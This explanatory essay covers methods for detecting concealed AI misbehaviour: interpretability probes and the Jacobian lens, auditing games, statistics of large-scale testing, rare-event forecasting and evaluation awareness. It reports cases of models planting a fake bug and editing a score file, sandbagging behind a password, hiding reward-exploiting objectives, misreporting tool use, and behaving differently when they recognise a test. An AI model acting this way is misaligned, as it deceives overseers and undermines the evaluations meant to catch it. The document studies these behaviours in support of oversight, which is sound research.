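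A language model processes text in a series of *layers*. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which every layer reads and adds to. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the input. The list after the last layer sets the probabilities for the next token. When the accounts assistant reads about Dana's double payment, its activations must somehow encode that fact, or it could not mention the error.

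Activations are easy to record but harder to interpret, because the numbers are unlabeled. However, a concept often corresponds to a *direction*, a particular pattern across many numbers, and a *probe* is a simple formula that measures how strongly that pattern is present. To build a probe for concealment, a researcher could record the activations from 500 runs in which the assistant went on to hide the double payment and 500 in which it reported it, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first to get a direction, v. To score a new run with activations h, the researcher multiplies each number in h by the matching number in v and adds up the products.

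Two other operations change the activations while the model runs. *Ablation* removes a component of the network or one direction from the activations. *Steering* adds a direction, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Suppose h had only two numbers, with h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0). The probe's score would be 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. Ablating v would change the activations to (0, 1), and steering with α = 2 would change them to (5, 1).

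Ablation and steering can test whether a direction causes a behavior, which a probe cannot. The assistant might hide the payment more often when the list of invoices is long, and a probe built from those 1,000 runs would then partly measure the length of the list. If removing the direction makes the assistant report the error, and it still does the rest of the accounts normally, the direction contributed to the concealment.

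A researcher can also run the same text through checkpoints saved before and after a stage of training, and compare the activations to see what changed. An employer who suspects that a clerk learned to keep quiet in their last job can't make this comparison, because there is no copy of the clerk from before that job.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported changing that unstated step inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Gurnee and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

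They first needed a direction for each word. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer alters what the model is likely to write, at that point or later. The effect varies from one text to another, so they averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], for t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the activations after the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much h_final,t′ changes in response to a small change in h_ℓ,t, and E is the average. Combining J_ℓ with the model's own rule for turning final activations into words gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can use these directions to list the words that the activations most favour, or to edit the activations.

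The experiment had four steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence and list the favoured words. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers.
2. Take the directions for "spider" and "ant", v_s and v_a, and measure how much of each the activations contain. Call the amounts c_s and c_a.
3. Exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activations alone, so that h becomes h + (c_a − c_s)v_s + (c_s − c_a)v_a.
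4. Do this at every token and let the model finish its computation.

The model's most likely answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

The researchers repeated the test on 50 questions with a known hidden step, choosing each substitute at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the substitute became the model's first choice in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5, 70 per cent on the larger Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

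Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number. If the direction for "spider" had instead contained a little of the direction for "8", swapping the animals would have changed the answer directly, and both swaps would have taken effect at the same layers.

The method worked less well when the researchers applied one swap to many kinds of question, for example replacing France with China in sentences about capitals, languages and continents. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present. They worked best for countries and worst for number words, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

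Another of their experiments shows why a reading needs a causal test. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the lens listed "Spanish" whatever task followed. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model and asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage after the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe would have detected "Spanish" in both tasks, although the model relied on what the probe detected in only one of them.

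Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all of a model's reasoning passes through the patterns their method can find, which account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations at any layer. Misbehaviour that a model has practised enough might bypass these patterns.

### Looking for signs of concealment

Anthropic applied the lens while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one session, the model was asked to find a bug in an operating system's core code, failed, and decided to plant a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before any word about deception appeared in the model's text. In another test, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system the score measured. The lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures.

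The transcripts record the misconduct in both cases, so these cases are better evidence that the listed words are meaningful than that the lens can find what a careful reader would miss.

A comparison of checkpoints gives evidence on that second point. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained a model in three stages. It first learned from documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. It then practised real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and began to misbehave more broadly. Finally, safety training made it behave well in conversation but only partly fixed its coding. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a checkpoint from each stage and to a comparison model with none of this training.

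The test used 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to validate credit-card numbers. The measure was how often, at the start of each reply, words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were among the ten that the lens ranked highest from the model's activations. The comparison model had almost none. The checkpoint trained only on the documents already had many, and the count rose after the coding practice, then fell partway after the safety training. No checkpoint showed any sign of this on requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor who applied the lens only to ordinary conversations would have found nothing wrong.

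### A chip with nothing hidden

The lens covers only part of what a model computes, and even recording and testing everything would not necessarily lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017) found this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, when they applied the standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, a computer chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They chose it because engineers understand it completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and directs units that store or add numbers. They tested whether neuroscientists' methods would recover that description.

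Jonas and Kording had far better data on the chip than anyone has on a brain. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors (tiny switches) connect. They then built a simulation accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which let Jonas and Kording record every transistor at every moment.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to only one or two games. Each of these helps with a simple job, such as adding two digits, that one game needs while starting and another does not, so a researcher who concluded that some were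 "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong.

Recording the transistors' activity worked no better. Some switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, but the researchers knew that the five they illustrated had no direct role in setting that brightness. A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few patterns identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but it did not explain how the chip processes information.

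Jonas and Kording noted that a brain differs from a processor in many ways, and that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip perform one operation at a time. This is easier with language models, because a researcher can write 50 questions that each need exactly one hidden step. The spider experiment is also a stricter test than removing a part. Damage to almost any necessary part will stop a game from running, but an intervention is much less likely to change the model's answer from 8 to the predicted 6 by accident.

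### Audits in which the investigators don't know the answer

Researchers who already know a model's flaw can easily overrate a tool that seems to find it. In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and another group looks for it without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to believe that the software grading its answers had odd biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to exploit them while hiding this from users. Most teams that investigated the model uncovered this objective. The successful teams had several kinds of access, including to the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the internal methods contributed.

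Gurnee and colleagues later tried their lens on the same model. Even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 words that the activations most favoured at the start of the reply. Neither word appeared for a version without the hidden objective. But the researchers checked for those two words because they knew the objective, so the test was not blind. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick them out of a list of mostly ordinary words, such as "chat" and "assistant", and then guess what they meant.

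*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test of internal methods, a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two of them were *sandbagging*, or hiding what they could do, and did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally. The team could also give any model misleading habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes for deception.

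The investigators judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three normal models. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. They had relied too heavily on transcripts and prompts, where the models' odd habits looked suspicious. The probes did better, giving the right result for one sandbagger across many tests, but the double negatives also set them off. The investigators struggled to calibrate the scores, so they didn't know how far to trust them.

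In a second round of 80 person-hours, the investigators could also train the models briefly. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Training sometimes improved a normal model too, so higher scores didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging, and the team judged only two models correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommended that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even if they cannot tell whether it was there.

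Both the failure and the success are limited evidence. The game had one team of investigators and few models. The flaw came from direct training, and a password-dependent flaw may be easier to remove than one that a model developed on its own. Some other internal methods looked promising when the researchers tried them after the game, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging.

In a larger test, a method that needs no access to the weights worked best. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, that the models did not admit to when asked. An AI agent then investigated them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write many varied prompts, so the advantage came from being able to question a model repeatedly.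 Hidden behaviours were easier to detect in models that had learned them from invented documents than in models that had learned them from examples of the behaviour, and extra training against confessing made detection harder still. A tool that works on one kind of test model may therefore do worse on flaws of unknown origin that arise in ordinary training.

### Two meanings of "white box"

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* described AI systems as "white boxes" and human brains as "black boxes", because developers can optimise a model's weights directly. For any output a developer wants to make more likely, they can compute a *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect that output's probability. If the assistant reports Dana's error with probability 0.4, the developer can calculate how to adjust all of its billions of weights to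 raise that probability, even without understanding how the network works. A manager can praise or reprimand a clerk but cannot calculate which connections in the clerk's brain to strengthen.

Some critics took "white box" as a claim that we understand the model. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2023), wrote in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that there is a huge gap between having the weights and knowing what goes on in them. He saw having the weights as a reason for hope, but the slow pace of interpretability as a reason for doubt.

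In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes tried to settle the argument by dropping both terms and stating two facts. First, a person can view every weight and activation in a language model and use gradients to adjust the weights, which is impossible even with a mouse brain. Second, if a model reliably answers "apple", it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana". Engineers can usually explain an aircraft's odd behaviour far sooner, and programmers can often explain a conventional program's in minutes. Byrnes thought that neither fact alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

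The spider experiment partly answers a question like Byrnes's, since it shows why the model outputs 8 and what would have made it output 6. But it identifies only one step and doesn't show how the network gets from "ant" to 6.

The sandbagging game supports Pope and Belrose's version, with one condition. Training removed the flaw even though the investigators didn't know how it worked or which models had it. But the training worked only when the training example came from the test on which the model was underperforming. Examples from tasks where the model already did its best had no such effect, and neither did training it not to refuse requests. Gradients can reach every weight, but someone has to choose the right examples. To train the assistant to stop concealing errors, someone might first need to know that it does so, and when.

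### Whether understanding will come in time

Soares accepted that researchers would probably work out what happens inside AI systems, and that studying artificial networks has large advantages over studying brains. But he expected them to learn how to make AI systems much more capable before they learned how to make them safe. For instance, they might notice that part of a network duplicates work done elsewhere, and developers would switch to a better design. For understanding to lead to safety, developers would have to stop improving capability in the meantime, just as it became easier and cheaper. He added that first scientific theories often fail outside the conditions in which people tested them, as Newton's mechanics did at high energies. A first theory of how AI systems think might fail in the same way when they become more capable than people.

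Gurnee and colleagues quickly used a finding about a model's internals to improve its behaviour. They had evidence that a model's unspoken reasoning uses the same internal patterns as the things it might say. So they interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it only on its written reflections in reply. It then behaved better even in tasks that were not interrupted, and removing the implanted concepts from its activations removed most of the improvement. But they describe this as a general-purpose way of shaping a model's thoughts, and nothing obvious restricts it to honesty. If it could also teach better problem-solving, the same discovery would speed up capability gains, as Soares feared.

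Optimists can reply that tools for looking inside AI models can be incomplete as long as they are better than what exists for people, and a manager can't run a probe on a clerk. Even a crude probe could help. Suppose the assistant hides an error in 10 of 1,000 runs, and a probe catches 9 of them but also raises false alarms on a tenth of the other 990. It would flag 108 runs, and only one in 12 of those would involve concealment, but reading 108 transcripts is much less work than reading 1,000.

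That calculation assumes that the error rates measured in testing still hold in use. In the sandbagging game, even a harmless habit like using double negatives raised false alarms. Managers can also understand clerks without instruments, because they know from their own lives what fear of a bad record does to people. They have no such experience of being a language model, so a tool for reading its activations may need to be considerably better than anything they use on staff before they trust it as much.

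## Testing many copies at once

Probes, rewinding and paired tests show what a model does in the cases a researcher examines, but a company that sells the accounts assistant to thousands of customers also needs to know what it does in other cases. Copying helps because the developer can test one copy and apply the result to the others.

### One copy as evidence about the rest

Suppose a company interviews one of its clerks and concludes that he would report a double payment even to a manager who punished bad news. The company has learned little about the clerk at the next desk, who has had other managers and has her own worries about her job. By interviewing a hundred clerks, it could estimate how common such honesty is among the staff, but it still wouldn't know whether any particular clerk it hadn't interviewed was honest.

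Two instances of the assistant with the same weights, context, environment and sampling settings have the same probability of hiding the double payment, and only random draws can make them act differently. A test in the developer's laboratory is then as informative about a customer's instance as a test of that instance would be. This stops being true when the situations differ. For example, an assistant may leave out the double payment more often if a customer has added "keep reports short" to its instructions.

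Holtzman and colleagues describe a generative model as a function of an input and a source of randomness. Copying lets a developer draw new random numbers as often as its budget allows, but it does not supply new inputs, and finding them is much of the difficulty of testing a model.

### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose the developer runs the assistant on 10,000 sets of accounts, drawn at random from the kind that customers will submit, and it never hides an error. If the true rate of concealment is p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

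(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the solution is

p ≈ −log(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 10 million customer uses of the assistant would produce about 3,000 concealed errors. The real number may be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 3,000. To lower the bound to one expected error in those 10 million uses, the developer would need 30 million clean tests.

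This is far better evidence than anyone has about a clerk. Running many copies makes testing easier, but it also makes rare failures matter more. A clerk who hid 3 errors in 10,000 might do so once or twice in a career, whereas the assistant handles more accounts in a week than a clerk does in a lifetime.

The bound assumes that someone would recognise a failure on seeing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) searched about 700,000 real replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. More cautiously, they assumed only that their automated search would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5 per cent chance of missing any of them. The search could therefore rule out only kinds that occurred in more than about 1 reply in 35,000.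 The 3/n rule would have given a limit almost seven times lower, at 1 in 233,000.

Testing on this scale still misses very rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. It has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million test runs.

### Why repeats of one case count for less

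The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the developer writes 50 scenarios about accounting errors and runs the assistant 20 times on each. That makes 1,000 runs, but if the assistant hides the error once in a given scenario, it will probably do so again, so the later runs add little information.

The size of this effect depends on the correlation between runs of the same scenario, written ρ. It is 0 if two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way. For n scenarios run m times each, the *effective sample size*, meaning the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average, is

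nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 50 scenarios, 20 runs of each and ρ = 0.8, this is 1,000/16.2, or about 62. More repeats would hardly help, because the figure can never exceed n/ρ, which here is 62.5. The same 1,000 runs are worth much more when the developer spreads them over more scenarios:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 62 |
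| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 238 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 556 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If all 1,000 runs in the first row were clean, a developer who treated them as independent would calculate an upper bound of 0.3 per cent. With an effective sample of 62, the bound is nearer 5 per cent. This figure is rough, partly because the developer cannot estimate ρ from runs that all had the same result and has to use an estimate from similar tests.

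Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains where the correlation comes from. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that someone might have asked. If a test has n questions and the model answers each one K times, the variance of its average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

x is the model's expected score on a question, so Var(x) measures how much that score varies across questions. E[σ²] is the average variance between answers to the same question, and repeats reduce only this term. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly varies by question and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so asking every question twice removes a third of the variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds. ρ is Var(x) / (Var(x) + E[σ²]), which is 1/3 in this example.

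Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get a single answer per question. On a true-or-false question, a model that would otherwise have a 51 per cent chance of choosing "true" would then always choose it. In his example, this triples the minimum variance of the question scores, from 1/12 to 1/4.

Answers to different questions can also be correlated. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that the correct standard error for Anthropic's models on DROP was 3.05 times the standard error calculated as if the questions were independent, so the test provided about a ninth of the information that independent questions would have. Fifty versions of Dana's double payment with different names and sums would be correlated in the same way.

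*evalci* (2026) describes a software library that computes these error bars for model tests with related questions or repeated answers, using methods that are all decades old. The paper attributes Miller's threefold gap to repeated sampling of the same question, but he measured it on questions that share a passage. Repeats can cause a larger gap, as in the example with 50 scenarios, where the correct standard error is four times the naive one.

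### Estimating behaviour that is too rare to see

Repeats are more useful for estimating how likely a behaviour is in one situation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small models that developers had trained to refuse them. When the models always chose the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but with more after 1,000 samples per request.

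Small probabilities like these are the raw material for a forecasting method by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They call the probability that a given input produces the behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Most of the danger comes from the few inputs with the highest values, and a small test probably won't include the worst of them. The method estimates how bad those would be:

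1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every input in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to shares too small for the test to contain, such as one input in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which produces the straight line.

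Suppose one set of accounts in 100 gives the assistant at least a 0.1 per cent chance of hiding an error, and one in 1,000 gives it at least a 1 per cent chance. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line holds, it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of sets. The worst set in 10,000 would give the assistant about a 5 per cent chance of hiding an error, and the worst in 100,000 about 13 per cent, although the developer never tested one above 1 per cent.

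To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time overall, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were very far off.

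Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses replies that give the same information in other words. A smaller test sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and 75 per cent of them were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

In another experiment, closer to the accounts assistant, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer sought power or avoided a shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 for questions on which no tested instructions had made the bad answer the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in those cases.

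The method depends on the test inputs coming from the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in use. Jones and colleagues note that attackers adapt their requests and people use more capable models in new ways. The ten highest scores also vary from one test set to another. The researchers did not check forecasts for deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the test, though major services handle billions of requests a day.

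Angell and colleagues made the first step cheaper with *importance sampling*. They steer the model so that it misbehaves often. They then sample replies from the steered version and reduce the weight of each one according to how much less likely the original model was to write it:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is one of k sampled replies, p and q are its probabilities under the original and steered models, and h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the assistant hides Dana's payment in 1 run in 10,000. In 500 ordinary runs, the developer has a 95 per cent chance of never seeing this happen. The steered model might hide the payment in 250 of 500 runs. If each of those 250 replies is 5,000 times as likely under the steered model as under the original, the estimated rate for the original is 250 × (1/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000.

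The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which replies are harmful. Direct sampling is also a poor check on the rarest behaviour, because 10,000 samples would contain only about one example of behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues tested only short exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

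*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour without access to a model's weights. It suits behaviour that comes in degrees, such as writing far too long a reply. The researchers generate prompts with a fixed mathematical rule, keep those that produced the longest replies, make small changes to them, and retain only changes that keep the replies at least that long. Then they raise the minimum length and repeat. If they keep the top tenth in each of three rounds, and a quarter of the last group reaches the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 1 in 4,000. They obtained estimates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 test runs.

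These probabilities apply only to prompts that the rule generates, which may not resemble what users type. Eshra and colleagues offer them as a common measure for comparing models, and warn against reading them as rates of the behavior in actual use. Concealment would also be harder to estimate this way, because there may be no intermediate behavior between hiding a payment and reporting it.

### When every copy has the same flaw

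If the assistant overlooks duplicate invoices from suppliers who use a certain template, every instance at every customer has that weakness, whereas a company with a thousand clerks will have some who catch the duplicates.

The correlation ρ that reduces the value of repeated tests also measures how strongly failures cluster. Suppose each of a thousand clerks independently has a 1 per cent chance of missing an error on a new invoice template. On average, ten miss it, with a standard deviation of about 3. If a thousand instances of the assistant receive the same invoice, with the same average miss rate across templates but ρ = 0.8, the average is still ten, but the standard deviation is about 89. On most templates, few or no instances miss the error, and occasionally most of them do.

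Having a second worker check the first one's work is a weaker safeguard when both tend to miss the same errors. Two clerks who each miss 1 per cent of errors independently will both miss only 0.01 per cent. Two instances with the same miss rate, but a correlation of 0.8 between their misses, will both miss about 0.8 per cent, so the second catches only a fifth of what the first overlooks. Giving the checking instance different instructions may lower the correlation, but the developer would have to measure by how much.

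Such correlations can be strong. When Thinking Machines Lab asked a model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, every answer opened with the same words, so a mistake there would have appeared in all of them. Changing the wording of a question weakens the correlation but doesn't remove it. MGSM, a mathematics test, asks each of its 250 problems in ten languages. In Miller's results, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated by treating all the answers as independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between answers to the same problem in different languages.

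A flaw that every copy shares may still appear in only a few replies. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". In GPT-5.4 this happened in about 35 of every 100,000 replies, so a test of 500 ordinary replies would have had an 84 per cent chance of missing it.

An attacker can exploit the copies' uniformity. A dishonest supplier who discovers an invoice layout that the assistant misreads can send it to every company that uses the assistant, whereas the same trick might fool one clerk and alert the next. The 3/n bound doesn't apply here, because it assumes accounts drawn at random and the supplier has deliberately chosen one that the assistant gets wrong.

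People also make the same mistakes when they have had the same training or use the same faulty spreadsheet. Copies of an AI system that share weights are much more likely to fail in the same way, but this means that a developer who confirms one customer's complaint learns something about every other customer's assistant.

### Finding new situations

Angell and colleagues measured how much the wording of a request affects the probability of a harmful reply. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and not trying to defeat the models' safeguards. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's model Phi-4, it was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst of the 25 versions. Repeating the original request a thousand times would almost certainly have produced no harmful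 replies.

The researchers also used the estimates from 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the risk from the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were accurate. But they say they split the reworded requests at random, so nearly every request in the second group probably closely resembled one in the first. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the method works for requests on new subjects.

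A company's own records may be the best source of realistic test situations. Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write one instead. This gave them a random sample of what people ask and made the model less likely to recognise a test. They compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that the predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5.

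The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate of disallowed content changed by at least half, compared with 7 for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than a forecast that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed.

Identical weights don't guarantee that a copy will behave the same way in tests as in deployment. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, their largest error. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. The error remained even though the model and the kinds of conversation were now the same, so it came mainly from differences between the test software and the live service.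 They estimate that without those differences, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

Old conversations also go out of date. Misbehaviour rates often varied more during the weeks one model was in use than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Outside auditors have to rely on public collections such as WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

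No archive contains situations that a new ability creates. If the next version of the accounts assistant can make payments as well as record them, no earlier conversation will show what it does after it pays the same invoice twice.

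## Whether a capable model behaves the same when it is tested

Every method described so far uses some instances of a model as evidence about others, which works only if the model behaves the same in a test as it does in use. A clerk who knows that auditors are present may check each invoice twice, so the auditors learn little about how the clerk usually works. This is an *observer effect*, in which measuring something changes it. In 2023 Holtzman and colleagues listed freedom from observer effects among the advantages of studying generative models, and they were right in a narrow sense.

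### The same input, whatever the purpose

Identical copies in the same situation act with the same probabilities, whatever the tester's purpose. If an auditor and a customer send the accounts assistant the same text, it is equally likely to report Dana's double payment to each of them. Holtzman and colleagues contrasted this with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve problems but was reading its audience's reactions. A language model can't respond to a tester's facial expressions unless someone describes them in the text.

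However, an auditor rarely sends a model what a customer would. The auditor's test file might contain twelve invoices for round sums from "Acme Supplies" and one obvious double payment, while the customer's file has four hundred invoices, misspelt names and three years of arguments about late deliveries. The developer measures P(report | test file) but wants to know P(report | customer's file). These are equal if the files are identical, but if the files differ, the developer can't infer how the two probabilities compare from the absence of observer effects.

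*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises it is being tested, or behaves as if it does, and the term implies nothing about consciousness. The worst case for a tester is that the assistant reports errors more often because the file looks like a test. The tests would then overstate its honesty, however many were run.

Holtzman and colleagues wrote that when testers use a commercial API, one test can change the results of the next, because companies often fix the bad behaviour they expose.

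### Asking a model whether a transcript is a test

The most direct way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to show it a transcript and ask where it came from. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including coding sessions published by programmers. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether someone wanted to get a task done or to measure the model's performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test, so four out of five gave 0.8.

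They summarised the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did best. Li and colleagues report that Needham and colleagues (2025) ran the first systematic study of this kind, on nine leading models, and reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The two studies used different transcripts, so the increase from 0.83 to 0.89 may not reflect progress.

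The question researchers ask can matter as much as which model they ask. Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions, which they picked because they worked well on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model, which raised the AUROC by up to 0.08. When GPT-5.4 was asked about the motive behind a set of programming problems, it almost never answered that someone wanted to measure a model, but when asked where the same problems came from, it nearly always answered that they came from a test.

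Li and colleagues also found that 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores for real transcripts depended on which model had written them. All six judge models rated sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most genuine. A study that takes its real transcripts from one company's models and its tests from another's may therefore partly measure writing style.

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably gives an upper limit on its ability to notice tests unprompted, if it answers honestly. Li and colleagues know of no study that has checked whether this limit holds, and a model that hid its ability to spot tests would score low.

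### Unprompted remarks and internal signs

Researchers can also count how often a model writes, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such reasoning in up to a third of its scheming tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported that the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, cited by Li and colleagues, later found that related reasoning in OpenAI's o3 emerged purely from training for capability. If this also happens in other models, a developer can produce the habit without training a model on safety tests.

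Measured rates of evaluation awareness depend heavily on the tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during training, while *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 10 to 15 per cent in behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. These figures probably come from different scenarios. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60 per cent. That score is hard to compare with either set of figures for Claude.

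Developers publish a *system card* with each major model, describing its tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an Anthropic system card reporting that, in 2026, an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model remarked on the tests too often for the results to be reliable.

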